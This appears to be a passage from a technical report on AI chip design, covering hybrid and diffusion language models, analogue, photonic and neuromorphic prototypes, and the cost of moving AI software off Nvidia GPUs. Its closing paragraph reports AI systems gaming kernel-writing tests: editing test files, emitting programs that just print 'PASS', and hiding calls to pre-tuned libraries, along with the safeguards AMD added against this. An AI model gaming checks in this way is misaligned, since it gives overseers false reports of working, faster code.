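$$2 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 4{,}096 \text{ bytes per token}$$

or 410 megabytes for 100,000 tokens. Suppose that each linear layer has 64 states of 128 by 128 numbers. It then stores 2.1 megabytes, however long the text. The table assumes 8-bit weights and one Rubin GPU, at the lower of Nvidia's two bandwidth figures.

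| Measure | Full attention in all 80 layers | Full attention in 20 layers, linear in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache for one user | 32.8 GB | 8.2 GB |
| Fixed states for one user | none | 0.13 GB |
| Users who fit on the GPU | 6 | 26 |
| Most tokens per second for all users | about 430 | about 1,740 |

The hybrid serves 26 users, about four times as many as the full-attention model's six, at nearly the same speed for each. It saves no memory at short context lengths, because a linear layer's states take up as much space as 512 tokens of cache. With 26 users, the hybrid does about 19 calculations for each byte it reads, twice as many as the full-attention model, but this is still far below the 911 calculations per byte that the Rubin GPU can do.

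A hybrid therefore makes long conversations cheaper to run on a GPU but does not remove the bandwidth limit. It also weakens one argument for buying chips with very large memories. But its full-attention layers still need a cache that grows with the text, so a chip with room only for the other layers' fixed-size states could not run the whole model.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion models come closest to solving the GPU's problem with decode. A diffusion model starts with a stretch of blank or random tokens and revises them all in parallel over several passes, rather than writing one token per pass. Many versions finish one block of text before starting the next so that they can cache what they have already written. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses the roofline model to compare diffusion with token-by-token generation.

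Suppose a model writes blocks of 32 tokens in eight passes. It produces four tokens each time it reads the weights, but does eight times as much arithmetic per token because it recalculates every position in each pass. For the 70-billion-weight dense model on one Rubin GPU, the speed limit for a single user rises from 274 to about 1,100 tokens per second. With 325 users at 4,000 tokens each, total output falls from about 21,700 tokens per second to about 14,500, because the extra arithmetic takes longer than the memory transfers it saves.

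Tests of real models show the same pattern. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (2025) finds that ordinary models generally produce more tokens per second than diffusion models, and that techniques for speeding up diffusion help mainly with small batches.

Speculative decoding, which uses a small model to guess tokens, offers much the same benefit with less arithmetic. In the Qwen team's tests with four guesses at a time, each check by the large model yielded about four tokens on average. The large model processes about five positions per check, while the diffusion model in the example processes 32 positions eight times to produce 32 tokens. Speculative decoding also keeps the large model's quality, which diffusion has had difficulty matching. In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (2024), Nie and colleagues found that diffusion models improved with compute at a similar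 rate to ordinary ones but needed about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

If diffusion language models caught up in quality, they would favour GPUs over decode chips with little arithmetic capacity, at least for services with few users per chip. Companies have tried them on a small scale. Inception Labs sells one called Mercury, which ran at more than 1,000 tokens per second on H100 GPUs in 2025, and Google showed an experimental model, Gemini Diffusion, the same year.

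### Very low-precision weights

Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 limits each weight to −1, 0 or 1, so a weight carries about 1.58 (log₂ 3) bits of information. Multiplying a number by such a weight means adding the number, subtracting it or skipping it, so a chip would need almost no multipliers for this part of the work. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), Microsoft's researchers trained BitNet and 16-bit models on the same 100 billion tokens. With three billion weights, BitNet performed about as well as the 16-bit model, used 3.55 times less memory and ran 2.71 times as fast on a GPU. The researchers also called for hardware designed for such models. In 2025 Microsoft released a two-billion-weight version trained on four trillion tokens, but compared it with other companies' models, which were trained on different data.

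A 70-billion-weight model of this kind would take up 13.8 gigabytes and fit on 28 Groq chips, compared with 140 at 8 bits. It would also run faster on an ordinary GPU, at up to about 1,390 tokens per second for one user, compared with 549 at 4 bits and 274 at 8 bits. The GPU would have to unpack the weights into a format its Tensor Cores accept, and its arithmetic would be no faster. But arithmetic rarely limits decode speed, so a chip without multipliers would mainly save silicon and energy.

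Developers have been more cautious with large models. DeepSeek V4 stores its experts' weights in 4 bits and was trained with that rounding in place. DeepSeek says that existing chips multiply 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than two 8-bit numbers, but that future hardware could do the mixed multiplication a third more efficiently. DeepSeek adopted the format anyway because smaller weights save memory on any chip.

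### The hardware lottery

These experiments all ran on existing chips, which may have favoured some ideas over others. Hooker calls this the hardware lottery, where an idea can win over a better one because it suits the available hardware and software. Her main example is neural networks, for which researchers had most of the necessary algorithms decades before they had suitable chips.

Mamba shows that the hardware lottery, in which ideas succeed partly because they suit existing hardware, can change an idea without eliminating it. Earlier state-space models treated all tokens alike, so a GPU could process a whole text with a convolution. Mamba can't use a convolution because the way it updates its state, a running summary of the text, depends on the text itself. Gu and Dao wrote a special GPU program for it, but the program made little use of the Tensor Cores, the GPU's units for matrix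 multiplication. For Mamba-2, they used a single number in each head (one of the parallel parts of a layer) to control how fast the state fades. This turns most of the work into multiplication of matrix blocks and makes the core layer two to eight times as fast. The latest version, Mamba-3, can combine several inputs in each update of the state and read several outputs from it, which gives the GPU more arithmetic to do while it waits for memory.

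Gated DeltaNet also uses one number per head to set how fast the state fades. Kimi Delta Attention, the form of linear attention in Kimi Linear, uses a separate number for each row of the state, and Zhang and colleagues needed a new algorithm to run it efficiently on GPUs. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention in models of five to 15 billion weights lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by two to six points. The simpler design had therefore sacrificed some quality, which better software recovered on the same kind of chip.

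Good ideas that failed only because they lacked suitable hardware are harder to find. Hooker's best-known candidate is the capsule network, an image classifier meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. Nobody showed that it would beat ordinary networks at large scale, but slow hardware also made that experiment too expensive to run. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know what would have happened on a different chip.

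Unstructured pruning is a stronger example because researchers know it works. It removes individual weights that contribute little, wherever they are in the matrix. A GPU gains almost nothing from the scattered gaps because its matrix units process whole blocks. Hooker expected later chips to correct this, and Nvidia's A100 partly did, by skipping two weights in every group of four. Mixture-of-experts models also skip weights, but in whole blocks, which suits GPUs. Other ideas, such as spiking networks and energy-based models, may need entirely different kinds of devices.

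In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) accepts that the hardware lottery can speed up research by concentrating effort on what already runs well, but worries that specialised AI chips could narrow the choice of algorithms too early. The alternatives that have spread so far consist mostly of matrix multiplication, which TPUs and other AI chips also do well. They may change how much memory buyers want for each unit of arithmetic, but they give buyers little reason to abandon matrix-multiplying chips.

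### What leading models use

Tan and colleagues list the designs of 11 leading open models as of 22 September 2026:

| Attention design | Models |
|---|---|
| Linear in three layers out of four, full in the rest | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-2.4T, Qwen3.8-27B |
| Linear in about three layers out of four, sparse in the rest | GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
| Sparse or compressed in all or most layers | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, MiniMax-M3 |
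| Recent tokens only in most layers, full in the rest | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| Full in every layer | K2-Horizon |

Ten of the 11 are mixture-of-experts models, including K2-Horizon, which uses full attention. The exception, Qwen3.8-27B, is a hybrid, so none of the 11 is a dense transformer in the original sense. All of them still have some layers that can look up individual tokens or groups of tokens. In Tan and colleagues' larger collection of model releases, the share that mixes different kinds of attention rose from none of six in 2022–2023 to 17 of 27 in the first nine months of 2026.

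The collection leaves out diffusion models by design. It also has little information on the strongest closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish comparable details. Kimi K3, a hybrid released in July 2026, came close to them. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, compared with 60 for Anthropic's best public model and 59 for OpenAI's. Moonshot says K3 improved 2.5 times as much per unit of training compute as its predecessor, but attributes this to several changes made together, including better data.

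### What small experiments can miss

The Qwen team's comparison of three kinds of attention used about 10^22 calculations per model, roughly a thousandth of a frontier training run. Results can reverse over such a range. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models using 10 million weights per token did worse than dense ones after 200 million tokens of training but better after four billion. Someone who had run only the shorter test might have given up on mixture-of-experts, which most leading models now use.

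Some faults appear only late in training. The Qwen team removed information about word order from a hybrid model's full-attention layers and saw little difference during the main training. After the later training that turns a model into an assistant, that version was much more likely to keep writing indefinitely. Similarly, a way of passing information between layers that used fewer computing resources seemed to perform almost as well at first but fell behind with further training.

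Training loss can also be a poor guide to benchmark performance. The Qwen team changed the connections between layers, which lowered the loss by only 0.002 but raised average benchmark scores by two points. When they enlarged a table of common word sequences, the loss kept falling but the scores stopped improving. New designs may also need different training settings. The team's new model worked best with larger batches and a higher learning rate than the old one, so testing it with the old settings could have understated its performance.

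MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, used a linear-attention hybrid in early 2025, returned to full attention later that year and adopted sparse attention in 2026. In its 2025 article *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, it wrote that the hybrid had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but was weaker at multi-step reasoning in larger models. It also complained that software for training and serving linear attention was immature. Moonshot and Alibaba have since trained hybrids with more than two trillion weights, so the weakness doesn't seem to affect every hybrid. But neither company has published a full-attention model of that size trained on the same data for comparison, and training one would be very expensive.

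## Laboratory prototypes that compute in other ways

Nearly all the chips described so far are digital, meaning they store each number as a string of zeros and ones and multiply with logic circuits. Intel's ETANN of 1989 was analogue. In an analogue chip, the size of an electric current can represent a number, and the physics of the circuit does the multiplication. Several laboratories have returned to this idea, using either current or light. Others are building chips whose circuits are active only when a signal arrives, or circuits that draw random samples from their own electrical noise.

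Researchers report energy use up to 90,000 times lower than a GPU's. The largest figures come from simulations or very small models, and leave out parts of the system that a working service would need.

### Multiplying with electric current

A chip for analogue in-memory computing holds a matrix in a grid of memory cells. Each cell's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it, represents one weight. The chip applies the input numbers to the rows as voltages. The current through a cell equals voltage times conductance, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up on a shared wire:

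$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

Here *V* is the voltage on row *i*, *G* the conductance of the cell in row *i* and column *j*, and *I* the total current from column *j*. The grid multiplies the input by the whole matrix in one step without moving the weights. In principle, this removes much of the memory bottleneck in decode.

The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip needs converters at its inputs and outputs. A grid of *N* by *N* cells does *N*² multiplications but only about 2*N* conversions, so a larger grid needs fewer conversions per multiplication. However, resistance in the wires distorts the results in large grids.

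IBM's Hermes chip has 64 cores, each holding a 256-by-256 grid of weights in phase-change memory, whose material conducts better when more of it is crystalline. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, list its efficiency as 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt. A Rubin GPU's peak 8-bit rate works out at 7 trillion per watt, including the power used by supporting equipment in the data centre. The comparison slightly disadvantages Hermes, which was made with a much older process, but it shows no sign of a hundredfold gap.

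Capacity is a bigger problem, because Hermes holds about 4.2 million weights. A 70-billion-weight model would need roughly 16,700 Hermes chips, compared with 140 Groq chips or a single Rubin. In one of the largest tests so far, in 2023, IBM ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five chips of another design. The network's accuracy was close to that of ordinary software, but an ordinary computer did some of the steps.

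Phase-change cells are also noisy, and their conductance drifts after the chip writes them. In *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices*, Spoon, Tsai and colleagues (2021) added similar noise during training so that the network learned to tolerate it. They studied BERT, an early language model, and left its attention calculations to digital circuits working with as few as 6 bits.

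Phase-change memory is poorly suited to attention. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)*, a review of a related technology, explains that a chip can write an ordinary layer's weights once and reuse them for the life of the model. But attention adds new keys and values for every token, and phase-change cells can't hold them in a KV cache because the cells are slow to write and wear out.

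Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025), in *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, used a different kind of memory, the gain cell, which stores a number as charge on a capacitor. It is quick to write, and reading it doesn't drain the charge. Their design has one grid for keys and another for values:

1. The chip writes the new token's key and value into the grids, replacing the oldest ones once the grids are full.
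2. The query enters the first grid as voltage pulses, whose lengths represent its numbers.
3. The first grid's output currents give the attention scores. A small circuit turns each score into a new pulse.
4. Those pulses go straight into the second grid, and a counter converts its output into digital numbers.

The scores therefore stay analogue. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) explains that the number of scores grows with the length of the text, and that converting all of them to digital can cancel the savings from analogue arithmetic.

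Leroux and colleagues simulated the circuits but did not build a chip. The design uses 4 bits for queries, 3 for stored keys and values, and 5 for outputs. They adapted GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights, to these limits, and it averaged 41.8% on a set of accuracy tests, compared with 43.0% for the original. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 51.7%, while the original scored 55.1%. A conventional model they trained from scratch scored 50.2%, so they attribute the gap to shorter training rather than to the hardware.

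Each attention head used 6.1 nanojoules per token. In measurements by Leroux and colleagues, an H100 used about 70,000 times as much energy and took 100 times as long, while a gaming GPU, the RTX 4090, used about 90,000 times as much energy. These figures cover only attention, not the layers that hold most of a model's weights, and they exclude the power that the GPUs draw when idle.

The job was also far too small to keep an H100 busy. At 6.1 nanojoules per head, the analogue design would use 73 nanojoules per token for the test's 12 heads, so the ratio of 70,000 implies about 5 millijoules for the H100. Reading the same 3 megabytes or so of keys and values would take less than 0.1 millijoules at Ma and Patterson's figure for HBM4. Most of the GPU's energy therefore seems to be overhead that a busy server would share among many users. Without that overhead, the advantage would be closer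 to 1,000-fold, still very large for this one operation. About two-thirds of the analogue design's energy goes to digital control circuits, so better memory cells alone would save little more.

The space the cells take up is a larger problem. For a model with the shape of Llama 2 70B, one user's cache of 4,000 tokens contains 655 million numbers. At the paper's cautious estimate of one square micrometre per cell, the cache would cover 655 square millimetres, most of the area of the largest chip a factory can print in one piece. Stacking the cells in 12 layers might reduce this to about 15 square millimetres, but nobody has shown that at this scale.

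The charge also leaks away. In ordinary silicon cells, it falls to about a third of its initial level in five milliseconds, but a user receiving 67 tokens per second waits 15 milliseconds for each token. Cells made with newer oxide transistors can hold their charge for seconds, which would be long enough for a fast system but perhaps not for a long conversation.

### Multiplying with light

A photonic chip represents input numbers as the brightness of light pulses in tiny channels. In the simplest designs, each pulse passes through a component that dims it in proportion to a weight, and a detector adds up the light from several channels. Pulses of different colours can share a channel, and light, unlike an electrical signal, doesn't have to charge a wire.

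In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on photonic processors from two independent teams. Earlier photonic processors had been capable of only simple demonstrations, according to heise online's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*. One team, at the Chinese company Xizhi (also known as Lightelligence), built a chip that multiplied 64-by-64 matrices and used it mainly for optimisation problems.

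The other, at the American company Lightmatter, ran complete neural networks, including the language model BERT, the image classifier ResNet and a program that plays Atari games. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the networks were nearly as accurate as with 32-bit digital arithmetic, without retraining. Analogue signals cover a narrow range of values, so the chip divides numbers into blocks and scales each block by its largest value. It also amplifies the analogue result before converting it to digital form, so that the converter can detect small differences.

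The processor does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt. Rubin does twice as many 16-bit operations per second per watt, even with the supporting equipment included. The gap is partly because the photonic chip, which Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues describe as a hybrid, uses light to distribute the inputs but electronic circuits to apply the weights and add up the results.

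The memory bottleneck also remains. The processor has four 128-by-128 grids, so it holds 65,536 weights at a time, and its speed implies that it uses each grid about 500 million times a second. To keep it busy decoding for a single user, memory would have to supply new weights at 33 terabytes per second, even if each weight took only one byte. Rubin's HBM, which feeds a far more powerful processor, supplies about 20 terabytes per second.

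Larger grids would help, and Physics World reports that the Lightmatter team thinks its design could reach 512 by 512 on one piece of silicon. Researchers disagree about whether fully optical grids can grow. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues, at IBM and Heidelberg University, estimated the limits of three designs, counting lasers and converters but not external memory. They assumed 8-bit inputs and outputs and the equivalent of 4-bit weights.

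| Design | What limits its size | Largest grid | Best efficiency (trillion operations per second per watt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microrings: each ring dims one colour | Number of colours that fit side by side | about 100 × 100 | 15 |
| Crossbar: absorbers dim each beam | Light lost when beams split and merge | about 100 × 100 | 0.4 |
| Interferometer mesh: chains of adjustable splitters | Loss in each splitter, manufacturing errors | about 800 × 800 | 10 |

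In an *N*-by-*N* crossbar, only 1/*N*² of the light from one input reaches a given output, or one part in 10,000 for a 100-by-100 grid. Stronger lasers can make up for this, but the power they need grows faster than the amount of arithmetic. In a mesh, the light passes through about *N* splitters in turn, so losses multiply. With 100 inputs, raising the loss in each splitter from 5.2% to 6.7% requires lasers about five times as strong.

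Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, are more optimistic and expect efficiency to improve rapidly with scale. All five work at Xizhi. They are right for small grids, where converters use most of the power, but the IBM and Heidelberg estimates suggest that optical losses eventually make efficiency fall as grids grow. IBM has an interest too, since it develops the competing electronic approach.

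The all-optical chips that researchers have built since then are still tiny. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, April 2026) presents a crossbar with nine inputs and three outputs, or 27 weights. The processor fits in a standard server rack and runs programs written in PyTorch, a common AI framework. A chip could avoid most conversions by keeping the signal optical from one layer to the next, which *Prospects of photonic computing for artificial intelligence* (Zhou and Dong, 2026) describes as the main alternative to building larger grids. Such a chip would also need optical components for every operation in a network besides matrix multiplication.

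Lightmatter now concentrates on using light to connect chips. In November 2025 it displayed four racks of production hardware, according to its company history, *Building What Comes Next*. GPU makers can use such links as easily as their rivals can, so the first large use of photonics in AI may well strengthen GPUs.

### What a hundredfold gain is worth

Lightmatter acknowledges that data movement would still limit efficiency even if arithmetic took almost no energy. To see by how much, suppose that multiplication accounts for a share *f* of a system's energy, that a new device makes it *s* times as efficient, and that converting signals adds a share *c* of the old total. The whole system then improves by a factor of

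$$\text{gain} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s + c}$$

If multiplication takes 40% of the energy and becomes 100 times as efficient, total energy use falls to 0.6 + 0.004 = 0.604 of what it was, a gain of 1.66 times. Even if multiplication used no energy, the gain would be only 1.67 times. If conversion uses a fifth of the energy that multiplication used to take, *c* is 0.08 and the gain falls to 1.46 times.

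A real service can be well above or below 40%. The table uses the earlier rough estimates for a 70-billion-weight model on a GPU and the same assumption about conversion.

| Job | Arithmetic's share of energy | Gain without conversion | Gain with conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, short context | 8% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ten users, 128,000 tokens each | 42% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 325 users, 4,000 tokens each | 88% | 7.9 | 3.3 |

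These shares count only the arithmetic and the reading of memory. Counting networks, CPUs and cooling as well would lower all the gains. Conversion could also take more than a fifth. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) describes a design for image-recognition transformers in which the analogue-to-digital converters use more energy than anything else.

More efficient arithmetic helps most in prefill, training and busy services, which already make the fullest use of a GPU. Training also tends to need higher precision, and Lightmatter says the energy use of photonic computing rises exponentially with precision. In-memory chips also save the energy of reading weights, which the formula leaves out. For the single user in the table, this saving would matter far more than the saving on multiplication, provided the whole model fitted on the chips.

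### Neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips, whose design is inspired by the brain, consist of many small units called neurons, each with its own memory beside it. A neuron sends a message only when its output is not zero, so inactive parts of the network use little energy. Intel's Loihi 2 is a digital chip of this kind, with 120 cores that can each simulate up to 8,192 neurons.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to the Loihi 2 chip. The model limits its weights to three values, as BitNet does, and has a fixed-size state instead of a KV cache. On Loihi 2, each weight takes 8 bits and most intermediate results take 16.

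A language model running on Loihi 2 would generate an estimated 41.5 tokens per second at 405 millijoules each, based on a preliminary version that ran on up to 32 chips. The same model used about 10,000 millijoules per token on an H100, and transformers of similar size used 700 to 1,200 on a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras. All the systems served one user at a time, which is normal for a robot but the worst case for an H100. When processing prompts of 16,000 tokens (prefill), the H100 used 0.9 millijoules per token, a quarter of Loihi 2's figure.

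Batching changes the comparison much more. If a Rubin GPU reached the earlier ceiling of 21,700 tokens per second across 325 users, it would use about 115 millijoules per token, including supporting equipment. That is less than a third of Loihi 2's figure, even though the GPU would be running a model 190 times as large. The small model also scored lower on standard tests, averaging 39.6%, compared with 41.1% for a transformer of the same size and 51.1% for Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen2, which had much better training.

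The main obstacle for Intel's Loihi 2 chip is the lack of a competitive algorithm that keeps most neurons silent. Intel's largest system, Hala Point, has 1,152 of the chips and does more than 380 trillion 8-bit synaptic operations per second on at most 2,600 watts. A GPU does many times more operations per watt when every neuron is active, and ordinary language models produce few zeros for the chip to skip. Hala Point can hold 128 billion connections, so a trillion-weight model would need about eight of these systems.

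IBM's NorthPole grew out of the company's brain-inspired research, but it is a digital chip that runs low-precision arithmetic on a fixed schedule rather than in response to events. That schedule and the 224 megabytes of memory spread among its cores make it more like Groq's chips than Loihi. In 2024, IBM reported that 16 NorthPole cards ran a three-billion-weight language model at 28,356 tokens per second, with less than a millisecond between tokens for each user. The cards used 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token, excluding the rest of the server. This is the most convincing language-model result in this group, but it comes from keeping memory close to the arithmetic, as commercial SRAM chips already do. Patel and Singh judge neuromorphic and photonic chips promising but not yet ready for production at the scale of the leading models.

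### Sampling from physical noise

Digital chips are built to suppress electrical noise. Probabilistic and thermodynamic chips use it to make random choices. Their basic part is often a probabilistic bit, a circuit that keeps flipping between 0 and 1. Its neighbours determine how often it is 1:

$$P(x_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(b_i + \sum_j J_{ij} x_j\right)}}$$

Here *b* is the bit's own bias and *J* is the strength of its connection to each neighbour. The designer or a training program chooses these numbers so that the chip most often visits the combinations that are most likely in the data. Reading the bits then gives a random sample, whereas a GPU has to calculate each probability and compare it with a random number that it also has to generate.

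*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) singles out diffusion models as a good match for such chips, because they create images by revising random noise in many small steps. Extropic, an American start-up, tested a related design in its October 2025 paper *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*. The company estimated that a chip of probabilistic bits could match a GPU on small black-and-white pictures of clothing using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. Extropic had built and measured the random-number circuit, but the figure for a complete chip came from a model. The company set 2026 as its target for Z1, a chip with hundreds of thousands of probabilistic bits.

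In one of the smaller experiments, researchers at the start-up Normal Computing connected eight circuits on a board and used the circuits' fluctuations to draw random numbers and invert small matrices. In their paper, *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023), they mention generative models only as a possible later use.

Better manufacturing would not be enough to make these chips useful for language models. For each token, a 70-billion-weight model makes only one random choice, after about 70 billion multiply-and-add steps. Making that choice 10,000 times as efficient would save almost nothing. Even in a diffusion model, a neural network does most of the calculation between random steps. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) therefore proposes running the network on a GPU and the sampling on a probabilistic chip. Its method builds the sampling step from the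 known interactions of a physical system, such as a grid of magnets, and nobody has a list of such interactions for text. Someone would have to find a way to generate text mainly by sampling, and show that it works as well as a transformer.

### Quantum computers

Quantum computers face a similar lack of algorithms. They store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and for some problems, such as factoring large numbers, they need far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for running or training a large language model. A quantum computer would also have to load the model's billions of weights, which are ordinary data, before it could use them. In their 2023 article *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Torsten Hoefler, Thomas Häner and Matthias Troyer compared a single A100 GPU with an optimistic future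 quantum computer that has 10,000 error-corrected qubits. They concluded that slow input and output would rule out most problems that involve a lot of data, and that the machine would mainly help with problems that have little data and an exponential speedup, such as those in chemistry and materials science. Lightmatter, which competes for the same investors, says today's quantum computers still have trouble correcting errors and scaling up.

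## Tests of how hard it is to move AI software off GPUs

AI engineers rarely write instructions for a chip directly. They describe a model in a framework, usually PyTorch (which began at Meta) or Google's JAX. The same line of PyTorch multiplies two matrices on a GPU, a TPU or a CPU. For each operation, the framework calls a kernel, a small program that does the arithmetic on the chip. The framework can also use a compiler to generate one kernel that performs several operations.

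CUDA belongs to the layers below the framework. It includes a version of C++ for writing kernels, a compiler, libraries of kernels that Nvidia has tuned by hand, and tools that show where a program loses time. AMD's counterpart is ROCm, whose kernel language, HIP, closely copies CUDA's. Google has a compiler called XLA and a kernel language called Pallas for its TPUs. OpenAI's kernel language, Triton, works on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. AMD reports that OpenAI uses Triton to tune its models for AMD's newest racks.

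A program written purely in PyTorch can move to any chip that has kernels for all its operations, but if a program includes its own CUDA kernels, someone has to translate or replace them first.

### Running and running fast

A correct kernel for multiplying two matrices takes only a few lines of code. For each number in the result, it fetches one row and one column, multiplies them pair by pair and adds up the products. For two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, it fetches every number 4,096 times, a total of 275 gigabytes. A B200 would need 34 milliseconds to fetch that much from HBM but only 0.06 milliseconds to do the arithmetic.

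The chip's caches would recover some of the loss, but a good kernel avoids most of it. If the kernel copies blocks of 128 by 128 numbers into on-chip memory and uses each number 128 times before discarding it, the fetching takes 0.27 milliseconds. Engineers then enlarge the blocks, fetch the next one while the chip multiplies the current one, and arrange the numbers in the order the Tensor Cores require. The best choices depend on the size of the on-chip memory and the shape of the matrix units, so a kernel tuned for one chip can run correctly but slowly on another.

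*KernelBenchX* (2026) tested AI-written kernels on several Nvidia GPUs. Among the correct kernels, 18% were slower than PyTorch's own on an A100, compared with 76% on an L20.

The same problem can arise between two chips from one company. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) explain in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD's MI455X has a completely different instruction set from its predecessor, the MI355X, and needs new kernels. Nvidia's Rubin has nearly the same instruction set as Blackwell, so Nvidia's customers can keep more of their old code.

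### What migrations have cost

Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting software for a specialised chip costs $11 per line. At that rate, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines would cost about $1 million, and rewriting Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million. The neural networks that Google moved to its first TPU had at most 1,500 lines each, so rewriting one would have cost no more than $16,500. Even a $1 million rewrite would hardly change the break-even point for a chip that costs $500 million to design.

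A price per line probably understates the cost of kernels, because they are short but take specialists a long time to tune. Thompson and Spanuth also point out that a company that has rewritten its software for TPUs would have to pay again to return to GPUs.

Most documented migrations go from Nvidia's GPUs to AMD's. This changes only the supplier and is probably the easiest move, because AMD's HIP closely resembles Nvidia's CUDA. AMD claims that most such migrations need no code changes. In AMD's own test on a program for antenna arrays, an automatic translator kept up to 81% of the CUDA code. Modular (2025), which sells a compiler for several makers' chips, got its software running on AMD's MI355X immediately after installing it, then spent two weeks tuning it.

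The first working version of a model's software on a chip can be much slower than later versions. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* first tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on the MI355X in February 2026, four days after the model's release. By May, the same chip produced up to 19 times as many tokens per second. Some of the gain may have come from a simple change of settings, since the later tests split the model across two or four GPUs instead of eight.

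In SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference*, the MI355X's throughput on another model rose 7.7-fold in 25 days, but it was still 4.7 to 5.3 times slower than Nvidia's GB200 racks. Software can't be the whole reason, because most of the AMD tests used four or eight GPUs, while the Nvidia rack links 72.

AMD's *Kimi K2.5 / K2.6 / K2.7-Code in MXFP4 Set a New Benchmark* (2026) reports that, besides kernels, its engineers had to optimise the exchanges between GPUs during each decode step and the scheduler that divides time between prefill and decode. Techniques that work separately can also fail when combined. Shan and colleagues describe a fault in AMD's software for running DeepSeek-R1 on several servers. With few simultaneous requests, the model wrote fluent but wrong answers and scored zero on a test of school mathematics, because a kernel used a piece of memory without clearing it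 first. AMD corrected that in June 2026, but with exactly 64 requests at once the score still fell from about 94% to 80%, and measuring speed alone would not have revealed either fault.

Training is harder to move, partly because training software is built on assumptions about the model as well as the chip. AMD found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has three types of attention and 256 experts, broke several assumptions in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training program. Much of the work of adapting the software would have been necessary on Nvidia's GPUs too. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes training on AMD GPUs at Meta. The company uses them alongside Nvidia's GPUs and its own chips to cut costs and avoid depending on one supplier. The move was harder because Meta had long written software specifically for Nvidia hardware.

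Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) reported in November 2025 that two of the largest models, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, were trained and run mostly on TPUs and Trainium rather than GPUs. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and assigns each job to the chip that suits it best. Neither company has published how long the porting took. Gemini is also hardly a migration, because Google had built its software around TPUs for a decade.

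Huawei's Ascend chips have a mixed record in training large models. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on them, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and that it returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Ascend for inference. Earlier that year, Huawei itself trained a 718-billion-weight model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, at 30% of their peak arithmetic rate.

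### Kernels written by AI

If AI systems could write fast kernels for any chip, most of this work would become cheap. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, built the test that later studies start from. It has 250 tasks in PyTorch at three levels: single operations, short sequences of operations, and whole neural networks. The AI system has to write a kernel that gives the same results as PyTorch but runs faster. The score is

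$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{\text{number of kernels that are correct and more than } p \text{ times as fast as PyTorch}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

In early 2025, with one attempt per task, the best models wrote correct kernels that ran faster than PyTorch's for 12% of single operations, 36% of sequences of operations and 12% of whole networks (the fast<sub>1</sub> score). When DeepSeek-R1 could run its kernels and revise them over ten rounds, its score on sequences rose from 36% to 72%. The models' kernels rarely used the Tensor Cores, the GPU's units for matrix multiplication.

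The original test was too lenient in some ways. It accepted results that differed from PyTorch's by up to 0.01, so a kernel could gain speed by calculating less precisely. It also timed only ten runs, after a single warm-up run. *The FM Agent* (2025) tightened the tolerance to 0.0001 and used 128 timed runs after 32 warm-ups.

Results also depend on what the AI-written kernels are compared with. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) argues that such a kernel is useful only if it beats what an automatic compiler can already produce. Current models rarely beat the compiler on compute-bound work, which requires careful planning of how data moves through the chip during the calculation. The models could beat PyTorch running without its compiler when they fused several memory-bound operations into one kernel, which avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back.

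AI systems also cheat on these tests. Shan and colleagues describe the safeguards that AMD had to add to its own kernel-writing tools. One restores the test files in case the system has edited them. Another looks for programs that just print "PASS", and a third blocks kernels with hidden calls to a library AMD has already tuned. An early version of one tool also mistakenly timed the old kernel instead of the new one.

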